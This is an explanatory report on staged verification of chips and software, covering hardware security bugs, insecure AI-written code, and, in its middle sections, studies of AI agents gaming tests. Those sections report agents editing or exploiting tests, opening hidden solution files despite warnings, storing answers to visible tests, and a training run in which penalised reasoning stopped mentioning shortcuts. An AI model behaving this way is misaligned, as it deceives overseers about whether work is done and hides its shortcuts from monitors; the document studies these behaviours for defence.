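Dessouky and colleagues, several of whom worked at Intel, tested how well existing methods find security bugs in RTL. They planted 21 bugs, most modelled on published vulnerabilities, in PULPissimo, an open-source chip with a small RISC-V processor. Their list of bugs also includes ten that were already in the design, which contestants discovered.

Fifty-four teams, seven of them from industry, entered a public competition. They could use any method, but nearly all relied on reading the code and simulating it. The researchers then tried two formal tools that chip companies commonly use. One checks stated properties, and the other checks information flow, meaning whether data can travel from a protected place to one where it should not go.

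| Found by | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Contestants and formal tools | 8 |
| Contestants only | 11 |
| Formal tools only | 7 |
| Neither | 5 |

The two approaches complemented each other well, as code reading and testing did in the railway experiment. Their totals, 19 bugs for the contestants and 15 for the tools, can't be compared fairly. The round on PULPissimo lasted only eight hours, and the ten original bugs are on the list because people found them. Of the 21 planted bugs, the contestants found ten. The paper's text lists two bugs as found by one team, but its table marks them as missed. The formal tools had a bigger advantage, because the researchers knew each bug in advance and wrote properties to catch it.

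Even with that knowledge, they could write suitable properties for only 17 of the 31 bugs. The property checker caught 15, including the six that the information-flow tool caught. So the main obstacle was stating what should not happen in a form the tool could check. The chip's size was another obstacle, because the tool ran out of memory when the researchers loaded the whole chip. They had to choose which parts to include and could have left out one that mattered. The formal tools found only 17% of the bugs that leaked secrets, compared with 60% of those that gave an attacker extra privileges, and they missed the one bug that let an attacker inject code.

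One bug that everybody missed was an encryption key stored in unprotected memory. The RTL describes how the key moves, but the firmware determines where it is stored and which parts of the chip may read that address, so nobody can tell from the RTL alone whether the key is safe. Checking the hardware and firmware together would show whether it is, but Dessouky and colleagues report that the standard tools of 2019 could not do so.

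They also found two leaks in Ariane, a larger open-source processor that can run Linux. In one, the processor took a different number of cycles to refuse access to forbidden memory than to report that an address was not in use. An attacker could use the difference to map memory that should be hidden. In the other, data fetched with system privileges stayed in the cache after the processor returned to an ordinary program. Standard tools did not model timing or cache contents, so the researchers had to find both leaks by reading the code. The timing leak involved at least seven modules.

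Security flaws left in a chip are expensive, and a firmware workaround may slow the chip down. Security was among the reasons for respins in the Siemens survey.

### What newer hardware checks can catch

Processor fuzzing has improved a great deal since then. A fuzzer generates random instructions, runs them on both the RTL and a reference model, and reports any difference. It then alters the instructions that reached new parts of the design and tries again. Fuzzing has shown that CVA6, formerly Ariane, executed some illegal instructions and mishandled some invalid addresses. *GoldenFuzz* (2025) reports five previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source processors and two in a commercial one. In two of these vulnerabilities, the processor ignored the required byte order for certain memory instructions.

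All of these depart from the published instruction set, so they are functional bugs that an attacker can use. An existing stage could have caught them with better inputs, which fuzzing supplies. Some security flaws therefore don't require adding a new kind of check to the verification ladder.

The amount of testing a fuzzer needs is less clear. TheHuzz, which researchers often use as a baseline, originally took 1.81 million tests to find the illegal-instruction flaw. Its code is not public, so other researchers rebuilt it from the description, and their versions found the same flaw after 93 tests in one study and about 1,480 in another. Murali and colleagues conclude that these inconsistencies make published comparisons hard to interpret. Claims that a new fuzzer is many times faster than TheHuzz therefore deserve little weight until TheHuzz's original code is public.

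Ordinary fuzzers would not find Spectre, because they compare results with a reference model. Revizor finds it by testing a finished processor against a contract. It generates a program and several inputs that the contract treats as the same, runs the program on each input, and compares the traces left in the cache. According to times collected by Murali and colleagues, Revizor found the kind of Spectre attack described above in under five minutes and another kind in 73 minutes. Reineke reports that a later version found previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors.

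Those times apply to a search that covered the part of the processor that leaked. Revizor monitors the cache, and engineers would have to build a new model by hand to look for leaks through another part of the processor. It also tests finished chips, when a fix may require a respin. *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (2025) describes a way to check earlier, by testing contracts on simulated RTL. The method targets two open-source processors, Rocket and the more complex BOOM, which executes instructions out of order.

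Proof methods have also advanced. *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024) checks whether speculation can leak secrets in one simple processor and three that execute instructions out of order. It uses JasperGold, the same commercial tool Dessouky and colleagues used in 2019, but adds logic to the design that records what the contract allows. This gives the tool a property to check. So the lack of such a property, rather than the solver, caused much of the gap in 2019.

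Reineke reports that proofs of contracts cover only relatively simple processors, and that commercial ones are probably too complex for even the companies that own the designs to prove. For now, a chip company could prove that a small security processor has no timing leaks under a given contract, but it would have to rely on testing for its main processor.

### AI-written hardware

The experiments that put AI-written circuits through compilation, simulation and synthesis recorded whether the designs worked and sometimes how large or fast they were, but did not test for security. A pass rate of 88% or 95% in one of them therefore does not measure how many of the circuits an attacker could exploit.

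There is reason to expect problems. Some of the benchmark testbenches passed a circuit whose output was inverted, and a testbench that weak would not detect a lock that ignored one bit of a password. The prompts also describe what a circuit should do, usually with no mention of an attacker.

Equivalence checking gives some indirect reassurance about security. If an AI-written module produces the same outputs as the original at every clock cycle, for every input, it cannot leak anything new through those outputs or their timing, but it will still have any flaw the original had. In the Tiny Tapeout experiment, only about a quarter of the modules that compiled met this standard, although the rest were not necessarily insecure or even wrong.

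A direct measurement would be fairly simple to set up. Researchers could ask a model to design security-sensitive parts such as debug locks and memory filters, run an ordinary testbench on each design, and then check the ones that pass against security properties the model had not seen. The 17 bugs for which Dessouky and colleagues managed to write properties would be a useful start.

### Software that works but is not secure

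*BaxBench* (2025) tests each AI-written program for both function and security. Language models write web application backends, the parts that run on a server, for 392 tasks that combine 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks. Even the leading models among the 11 tested rarely produced code that was both correct and secure.

SusVibes gives the AI a harder job, adding a feature to a large existing project. It is the work of Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, and tests "vibe coding", in which a person describes the goal in ordinary language and accepts the code with little review. They built its 186 tasks as follows:

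1. They found a change in an open-source Python project in which developers had fixed a known security flaw and added tests for it.
2. They went back to the version before the fix and removed the whole feature that had contained the flaw.
3. An AI agent wrote a request for the missing feature, without mentioning the flaw.
4. The agent under test wrote the feature, and the researchers ran the project's functional tests and its security tests on the result.

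The tests used four models with three agent frameworks, the software that lets a model read files, run commands and edit code. Each table cell gives the share of tasks where the code worked, then the share where it both worked and was secure.

| Agent framework | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 3 Pro | Kimi K2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 57.0% / 11.8% | 37.1% / 12.9% | 21.5% / 5.4% | 18.3% / 6.5% |
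| OpenHands | 53.2% / 11.8% | 50.5% / 10.8% | 36.0% / 9.1% | 19.9% / 8.1% |
| Claude Code | 41.4% / 5.9% | 34.9% / 6.5% | 40.3% / 8.6% | 12.9% / 3.8% |

The combination with the most working code solved 106 of the 186 tasks, but only 22 of its solutions also passed the security tests. Averaged over all 12 combinations, 35% of solutions worked and 8% were also secure.

Results on the SusVibes benchmark show that AI agents often repeat human security mistakes, and that a project's functional tests can miss them. But Zhao and colleagues generalize too broadly when they conclude that users who accept code once it passes functional tests will introduce a vulnerability around 80% of the time. Every SusVibes task involves a feature that a human programmer first wrote insecurely, and the rate for ordinary features is probably much lower. The researchers also kept only tasks whose functional tests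 accepted the original insecure version, which guarantees that those tests miss the flaw.

In another respect, the figures may overstate how secure the agents' code is. The average task has 67 functional tests but only 3.5 security tests, which check for the flaw that the developers had fixed. Code that passes the security tests could still have a different flaw.

One failure closely resembles a hardware timing leak. Asked to write the function that checks passwords in Django, Claude 4 Sonnet produced code that immediately rejected accounts with no usable password. The secure version still runs a password check for these accounts, so the answer takes about as long as for any other account. Both versions give the right answer, but an attacker who timed the AI-written version could work out which usernames exist.

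More capable models did not clearly write more secure code. With SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro solved twice as many tasks as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and twice as many securely. But on tasks that all four models solved, an average of 21% of the newer model's solutions were secure, compared with 30% for the older one. This comparison covers few tasks, because Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most 37 with any framework. It is weak evidence that security got worse, but it provides no evidence that security improved as fast as functionality.

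Zhao and colleagues added Gemini 3 Pro to a revised version of the study in 2026, but all four models date from 2025. Newer models may do considerably better, so the table is a poor guide to the current rate of insecure code. The flaw in the checking method does not depend on the model, because any test that accepted the insecure human version would accept the same code from a newer AI.

### Security as one more stage

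The obvious solution is to add security tests to the sequence. On the SusVibes tasks, a short set of them run after the functional tests would have rejected 84 of the best agent's 106 functionally correct solutions. Few stages would rank higher under the rule that orders checks by cost per rejection.

But those tests exist because someone had already found and fixed the flaw, and a team that asks an agent for a new feature has no such tests. Zhao and colleagues tried telling the agent what kind of weakness to avoid, which a team might manage without knowing the exact flaw. The number of working and secure solutions rose only from 22 to 28. Security warnings can also lead the agent to write code that doesn't work. When the agent had to work out the likely weaknesses itself, it produced 27 working and secure solutions, but its total number of working solutions fell from 106 to 93.

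An extra stage works best for flaws that break a rule people can state without knowing the particular program. For example, no program should write outside its own memory, and no processor should execute an illegal instruction. Engineers can look for violations of such rules by fuzzing, and Anthropic's proofs for 123 libraries ruled out memory errors in the test programs they covered. An extra stage also works for known flaws, because a team can keep a test for each one, and for timing leaks once somebody has written a contract, at least for small processors. Reineke describes a theorem that if a processor implements its instruction set correctly, engineers can check for leaks by comparing runs of the processor alone, without referring to the instruction set's definition again. This makes the extra stage easier to separate from the others.

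A contract works less well against leaks through channels that nobody has thought to include. It protects only against an attacker with stated abilities, and a processor that leaks nothing through timing may still reveal a secret to someone who can measure its power use. Kocher and colleagues argued that almost any observable effect of speculation could leak data, and listed the memory bus and the multiplier as possible routes besides the cache. Adding each new channel to the contract is worthwhile, but it happens after someone has discovered the channel.

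Other flaws depend on facts outside the code. The unprotected encryption key was one, because its safety depended on how the firmware set up the memory. Similarly, a debug port without a password may be reasonable on a laboratory board but a serious flaw in a games console, and if the RTL is identical, no test of the circuit can distinguish the two cases.

Chip companies already deal with this by writing a separate security specification near the start of a project. As Dessouky and colleagues describe, it lists what needs protection, how an attacker could reach it, and what abilities the attacker probably has. Engineers turn the list into checks, which run alongside the functional ones until tape-out. If the company reuses the design in a product that faces different attackers, it has to rewrite the list, because the old checks may all pass even though they protect the wrong things.

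## Code written to pass the check

Functional tests miss security flaws because testers don't try the inputs that attackers use. AI-written code may also work on the inputs that testers did try and on little else. A testbench protects poorly against this because it is designed to catch errors that arose independently of it.

### What a testbench assumes about errors

The Pentium 4 faults that Intel studied came from typing slips, miscommunication and design changes. None of these causes makes a fault more likely to be one that the tests miss. The faults that remain after several stages of verification are harder to find than average, but nobody produced them by trying one design after another until something passed.

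Mutation testing makes the same assumption. In the earlier example of an alarm circuit with a limit of 100, a testbench that tries 50, 100 and 150 catches both mutants, but it would also pass a circuit that sounds the alarm only at exactly 150. A typing slip is very unlikely to produce that circuit, but a process that rewards passing tests might. A high mutation score is therefore weak evidence about code chosen for its test results.

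### Two routes to passing without doing the task

Researchers call it "reward hacking" when an AI system scores well on a measure without doing the task the measure stands for. This can happen in two ways, and neither requires an intention to deceive.

One reason models write code just to pass the check is that training can reward it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a shortcut passes the tests, training strengthens it just as it would an honest solution. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, calls this "almost tautologically true". Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured the effect by comparing DeepSeek-V3 with a closely related model that differed in its reinforcement learning. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) report in *SpecBench* that the exploit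 rate was 0.6% without this training and 13.9% with it. The difference is large, but it comes from a single pair of models.

Repeated repair also selects for code that passes the check, even if the model never changes. The earlier calculation about retries assumed that each attempt had the same chance of fooling the check, but a search that builds on its best-scoring version can raise that chance. In one SpecBench experiment, an agent asked to write a C compiler produced a genuine one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden tests. It also produced a program that stored the answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search kept this fake compiler because it ranked versions by their scores on the visible tests.

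A capable model can also read the tests, work out what they require and write code to meet those requirements instead of doing the task. It may even say so openly, and a user who asks only for passing tests has arguably requested such code.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. The system improved the kernels by evolutionary search, repeatedly varying the better ones. Sakana claimed that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library.

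Outsiders could not confirm the speed-ups. Import AI (2025) reported that one of them had examined the kernels and found a fault in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Sakana acknowledged this in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). A kernel that skips part of its work can be extremely fast, so a search for speed will favour kernels that exploit such a fault. When a search produces a surprisingly large gain, engineers should check the measurement before accepting the result.

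A longer search can make the problem worse. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier study by the SpecBench team, let agents optimise kernels for 100 steps. It compared how often a kernel ran faster in isolation with how often it sped up the training of a whole model. The gap between the two rates grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. The study counts every kernel that is faster only in isolation as reward hacking, which is too broad, because a kernel can be genuinely faster without speeding up the larger program. The trend still shows that speedups in isolation became a worse guide to speedups in training as the search went on.

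### Most failures on hidden tests are not tricks

SpecBench has 30 tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. Each visible test checks one feature, while the hidden tests combine features that the specification already requires. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden pass rates tended to grow with program size. For each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, the 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points, although program size explained only a fifth of the variation.

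Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues call this difference the "reward hacking gap", but found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent had built parts that worked separately but failed together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its features did not share the information that a query combining them needs. *Countdown-Code* (2026) rightly warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not, by itself, evidence of reward hacking.

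Human supervision does not remove the gap either. SpecBench tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous supervision, with a respected suite of more than 900 test programs used during development. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Most of the failures occurred because it accepted invalid programs that it should have rejected. The development suite contained only valid programs, so nothing had prompted the model to handle invalid ones.

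### ImpossibleBench

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures gaming separately from ordinary failure by using tasks that no program that follows the task description should pass. The researchers had a language model alter the tests in SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, to contradict the task descriptions. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong answer, such as 3 when the description implies 2. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both the right answer and the wrong one.

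For SWE-bench, the researchers kept an altered test only if both the developers' real patch and an empty patch failed it, which left 349 tasks. Agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. The main instructions told them to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any agent that passed had broken the instructions.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. The 54% is better evidence of gaming, because an agent that sees a single wrong answer in a test may treat the test as correct and the description as mistaken. On the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 passed only 2.9%. More capable models generally had higher pass rates, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 gamed the tests less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

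The rates depended heavily on the conditions. All the figures below are for conflicting tests.

| Change in conditions | Model | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser instructions, SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 66% |
| Looser instructions, SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | 55% |
| Option to stop and call for a person, SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and call for a person, SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |
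| Several submissions with feedback instead of one, SWE-bench | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |
| Strictest instructions instead of loosest, LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |

Giving the agent a way to stop takes little effort, and the researchers report only a small loss of performance on the original tasks. This option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less than the two OpenAI models, so a team would have to test it on the model it uses.

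### Results on current models

Newer models still game tests. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 gamed 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks in ImpossibleBench. The same models gamed at most 2% of tasks on EvilGenie, where agents can also exploit the tests but the problems are ordinary programming puzzles. Because a model's rate can vary this much between benchmarks, no single figure describes its tendency to game tests.

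Roth and colleagues also built a benchmark from 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. They left the solution and the grading tests in a folder the agent could open, and software recorded any access. The table shows how often each agent opened or changed those files.

| Model | No warning | General warning against unintended solutions | Told not to open solution or test files |
|---|---|---|---|
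| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 7.0% |

The first column overstates misconduct, because the folder's note described the files but did not forbid reading them. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the work without it. The second column is more worrying, because many agents used the files despite a warning. It is also closer to real use, since a developer who knew about a particular loophole would normally close it.

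Warnings work unevenly in other tests too. Judges classed 57.1% of the submissions to the machine-learning tasks in *BAITBENCH* (2026) as reward hacking. A prompt about valid methods lowered the rate by only about six percentage points.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents in ten categories of work. In the software task, an agent must fix a bug in a project whose history already contains the fix, and looking for that fix counts as cheating. The last column averages all ten categories, which include mathematics, writing and games.

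| Agent | Software engineering | All ten categories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10% | 46% |
| Grok 4.7 | 15% | 78% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 39% |
| Kimi K3 | 53% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68% | 75% |

GPT-6 Sol's 0% rate of looking for the existing fix is encouraging, but it covers only one software task, and the model cheated in most of the other categories. The surrounding software also matters. Muse Spark 1.3's average, excluding the one category that does not use tools, rose from 41.6% to 96.6% when it ran in a general-purpose agent framework instead of its developer's own.

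Phan and colleagues also criticise ImpossibleBench because an agent that finds an obviously broken test may repair it and say so, which breaks an instruction but deceives nobody. CheatBench avoids this by making its tasks appear possible, but it relies on agents understanding that they are expected to work independently, which the prompt may only imply.

It is unclear whether more capable models game tests more. In CheatBench, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than newer models and found fewer opportunities to cheat. In SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps, probably because they could build programs that worked. Claude Opus 5.5's low average rate shows that a capable model need not cheat often.

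### A penalty that taught silence

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of shortcuts. This monitoring is useful only if the reasoning continues to mention the shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google's account of its training, describes a run in which a penalty meant for shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the written reasoning as well.

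The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the terms associated with them, fell by 61%, so anyone judging the run by the written reasoning would have thought it was going well. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts taken without mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned.

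In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning from the grader, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. The affected run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

### Products that behave differently under test

The best-known human precedent is Volkswagen's emissions software. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of selling diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests from signals such as speed and steering. The cars ran their full emission controls during a test but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

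Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by carrying measuring equipment in cars on ordinary roads. Repeating the official test or measuring more precisely would not have exposed them, because the cars were clean under test conditions. People at Volkswagen intended to cheat, but selection could produce a similar program without anyone intending it. The fake compiler was a crude example, since it gave right answers only for the programs in the visible tests.

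The chip industry's version is the hardware Trojan, a malicious change to a circuit that stays inactive until a rare event triggers it. A supplier could hide one in a block it sells to a chip company, or someone could add one at the factory. If the trigger is a single 64-bit value, a tester trying a billion values per second would need almost 600 years to try them all. The Pentium 4's multiplier fault was even harder to hit at random, but its rarity was accidental, whereas the author of a Trojan can choose how rare the trigger is.

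Equivalence checking can expose a Trojan that someone adds to the netlist, because the netlist no longer matches the RTL. It cannot find one that was already in the RTL, and it never examines the manufactured chip.

### Hidden tests

In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests from agents reduced gaming to almost zero, but it also lowered performance on the original tasks, because agents use tests to work out what the developer wants. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored the lost performance. This worked well against models that mainly edited the tests, but less well against models that wrote code to suit the tests.

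A compromise is to show the agent some tests and hide others, as SpecBench does. This requires a second set of tests and work to keep it out of the agent's reach, because agents do look for hidden tests. In *ProgramBench* (2026), models rebuild existing programs. When the three stronger models had internet access, judges flagged them for cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks, even though the instructions forbade it.

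Adding more visible tests is a less reliable solution. When agents in SpecBench could see tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that, on small puzzles, hidden tests added little to a language model's ability to detect clear cases of reward hacking. In ImpossibleBench, models that monitored the agents' work caught 86% to 89% of gaming on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on the larger SWE-bench projects. Hidden tests can also reject a broken program without anyone having to decide whether the agent gamed the visible tests.

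### Checks that never become feedback

A hidden test loses its value if its result goes back to the agent, or if a team keeps trying new versions until one passes. A program that fails on 1% of realistic inputs has about a 5% chance of passing 299 randomly chosen tests (0.99<sup>299</sup>). Passing about 300 hidden tests is therefore good evidence that a finished program fails less than 1% of the time, provided the tests resemble real use.

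Now suppose the team runs 20 such programs, each with a different fault, through the same tests and keeps any that pass. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%, because the team is now using the tests to select from many programs rather than to check one.

Google's training run is the most direct evidence for keeping one check out of the feedback, because a warning signal got worse once training acted on it. People can also work towards a number, as happened with Bhadra's testbenches, which appeared to meet their threshold. The drawback of holding back a check is that using a failure to guide a repair uses up the tests that revealed it, so the team needs new ones for the next version.

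Feedback probably helped the models repair their designs in the four-stage HLS experiment, so withholding all of it would be a mistake. A sensible arrangement is to use most checks for repair and reserve the last one for deciding whether to release the program.

### Separate authors for code and tests

If different authors write the code and the tests, one author's misreading of the specification will not end up in both unless the other makes the same mistake, as some programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. Chip companies have long separated the two jobs. A separate validation team found most of the Pentium 4's recorded bugs, though this does not show how much the separation helped.

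Separating the test writer from the coder does little to prevent gaming if the coder can see the tests. In ImpossibleBench, agents exploited tests they had not written. The test writer should therefore work from the specification without seeing the code, and the coder should not see all the tests. This adds a second piece of work and time spent settling disagreements, since either the test writer or the coder may have misread the request.

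*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) uses this kind of separation to find faulty tests before an agent starts work. One AI agent writes a formal specification from the task description and the existing code, without seeing the tests. Another translates the tests into the same formal language, and a third connects the two. Lean's proof checker then confirms any contradiction between them. All three agents use the same model, so they may share blind spots even though they see different material.

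### Proof against gaming

A proof can rule out stored answers because it covers every input. A program that satisfies a complete specification of a compiler must translate all valid programs correctly, not just the ones in a test suite. But a search can exploit an incomplete specification, such as the earlier one that let a sorting routine lose numbers, so proof also requires checking that the specification is complete.

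SpecGuard uses proof more narrowly, to show that a task and its tests conflict. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it produced proofs for 51.1% of SWE-bench tasks with altered tests, at an average cost of $0.26 per task. A human reviewer judged that 52 of 60 successful proofs across four models represented the original task faithfully.

Biyani and Dvijotham emphasise that SpecGuard wrongly cleared only 8.1% of the conflicted tasks, compared with 39.8% for a panel of AI judges. But SpecGuard was inconclusive on another 34.9%, while the judges always gave a verdict. If a team let the inconclusive tasks go ahead, 43% of the conflicted tasks would get through, slightly more than with the judges. Holding the inconclusive tasks back would stop about 92% of the conflicted tasks but also delay about 24% of the sound ones.

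Of 22 real conflicts from recent open-source projects, SpecGuard found nine, eight with proofs, and was inconclusive on twelve. It can remove some of the contradictions that can lead an agent to game the tests, but it does not check for tests that are merely too weak, such as those the fake compiler passed.

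## Staged checking in deployed systems, and agents that act

Besides testing their programs, companies that run large online services release each change gradually, monitor it and withdraw it if something breaks. Chips lack this protection. Gradual release works less well for AI agents that send money or delete files, because switching off an agent does not undo what it has already done.

### From a finished change to every user

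Google Cloud, which rents computing services to other companies, describes the route a code change takes:

1. For a major change, senior experts review a written design before work starts.
2. Automated tests run while the engineer writes the code. They include unit tests, fuzz tests and all but the largest integration tests.
3. Another engineer reads the change. After approval, the tests run again and the change joins the shared codebase.
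4. Larger tests cover everything affected since the last run, in settings that range from partly simulated systems to entire physical sites. Some of them check that engineers can withdraw the release safely.
5. A few machines receive the new version. Software compares them with machines that still run the old one, and the release pauses or reverses if any measure of health fails.
6. The release spreads in growing waves, typically over a week, and monitoring continues afterwards.

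Tannenbaum's *Continuous Integration*, a chapter of Google's book on software engineering, recommends running only fast, reliable tests before a merge, because engineers would wait too long if every test ran then. Slower tests run after the merge, and Google accepts that it will have to reverse some changes. Reliability matters as much as speed because a test that fails at random holds up engineers whose code is correct.

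Testing each change alone also misses some faults. Two changes to different files can each pass but fail when combined, which Tannenbaum says happens at Google on most days.

Servers for Google Takeout, a service that lets people download their data, often failed to start because of incompatible settings, and engineers found out only when the next day's version went to a test environment. The team moved this check earlier by starting every type of server in a small, isolated environment before each merge. According to Tannenbaum, this prevented 95% of server breakages caused by bad settings and halved the failures of the nightly release. The broadest tests could not run before merging, so the team ran them every two hours instead of once a day. When one failed, engineers had about a twelfth as many changes to search for the cause.

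Tape-out has no such gradual step, because the first chips contain the whole design. A chip company therefore has to find, before tape-out, some faults that an online service can leave to its last stage.

A small release still misses rare faults. Suppose a service handles a million requests an hour and sends 1% of them to the new version. A fault that crashes one request in 100,000 will appear about once every ten hours, which is easy to mistake for noise. After full release, it will appear ten times an hour. A week-long release may not reveal a fault in month-end billing or a security flaw that no attacker has tried yet. Google Cloud therefore tells engineers handling an incident to reverse any recent release they cannot rule out as the cause.

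AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, warns that reversing a release can cause failures even when the old and new versions both work well. For example, if the new version stores dates in a new format, the old version may be unable to read them. Engineers can avoid this by first releasing a version that reads both formats, then a later version that writes the new one. Amazon calls choices that are hard to reverse "one-way doors" and tells its engineers to avoid them. AWS's *Use staggered deployment and release strategies* also limits the speed of releases, with a typical update replacing at most a third of the machines at a time.

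### Holding back the riskiest changes

Even this sequence lets some serious faults through. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a large, unnamed technology company whose engineers submit tens of thousands of changes a day. The changes go through automated tests, review and a limited release, but a small fraction still cause severe incidents. The company used to ban all changes during its busiest sales periods, which reduced the risk but also stopped harmless work.

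Several companies now try to predict which code changes are dangerous. Meta scores each change for its risk of causing a severe fault that affects users, and can hold back changes that score above a threshold. The aim, according to Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, is to catch a large share of severe faults by delaying a much smaller share of changes.

*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, 2026), a study at Amazon's Prime Video, used language models to extract features of each code change, such as its type and any breaches of coding style. The best predictor found an average of 83% of the risky changes in two datasets. Its other reported score implies that about four in five of the changes it flagged were risky, though that proportion would be lower in a company where risky changes were rarer than in the data. Code complexity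 was a much better guide to risk than the number of lines added or deleted, which was a poor one.

Such predictions could direct reviewers to the AI-written changes that need their attention. If language models let a company submit ten times as many changes, and the same share gets past the checks and causes incidents, the company will have ten times as many incidents. Reviewers would also have ten times as much to read. Google Cloud's systems allow code into production only after someone other than its author has approved it. Approval by a second copy of the model that wrote the code might technically satisfy that rule, but the second copy could repeat the first one's mistakes.

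### Whether late fixes cost more in software

Google Cloud justifies early testing by saying that bugs cost dramatically more to fix the later engineers find them, and Tannenbaum calls the increase almost exponential. They sensibly point out that an engineer who did not write the change may have to investigate the bug, and that the author may have forgotten the details. But neither gives measurements, and the published evidence shows a much smaller increase.

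In *Are delayed issues harder to resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced almost every citation of the claim that errors cost more to fix the later they are found to a 1981 book by Barry Boehm or related works, which used data from large projects in the 1970s. Later reports include IBM's claim that errors cost 117 times as much to fix after delivery as early in a project, and Toshiba's claim of 137 times. The data behind these claims are not available to check.

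Menzies and colleagues then examined about 47,000 fault records from 171 projects run between 2006 and 2014. Developers had timed how long they took to investigate each fault, fix it and check the fix. The table shows the median times in minutes.

| Where the error arose | Found in the first review after it | Found in unit testing | Found in integration testing | Found in system testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
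| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

The differences within each row were not statistically significant, and Menzies and colleagues concluded that late fixes were not consistently or substantially harder. That rules out explosive growth in the effort needed to fix errors during these projects, but it does not show that timing never matters. Their definition of the effect was demanding, since it required the effort at a late phase to exceed the total for all earlier phases. Among requirements errors found by reviewers, the slowest tenth took at least 42 minutes to fix. Among those found in system testing, the slowest tenth took at least 126 minutes.

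The projects were also small, with a median of six people, 61 days and about 4,200 lines of code. All used the same disciplined development method, and two of the paper's authors worked for the organization that promoted it. Most importantly for release decisions, the records stop before delivery, so they don't include the cost of an error once customers depend on the program.

Shape of Code's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* (2021) plots 7,000 faults from a single safety-critical project and finds that fixing time did increase, roughly with the square root of the number of phases between the mistake and its discovery. A fault found four phases later would take about twice as long to fix as one found one phase later. The analysis treats all phases as equally far apart, so the exact curve is uncertain.

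The work of editing the code is therefore a weak reason to insist on finding faults early. The damage a fault does before it is found is a better reason, and that damage varies enormously. Shape of Code also points out that finding a fault early has its own cost, which the usual argument leaves out.

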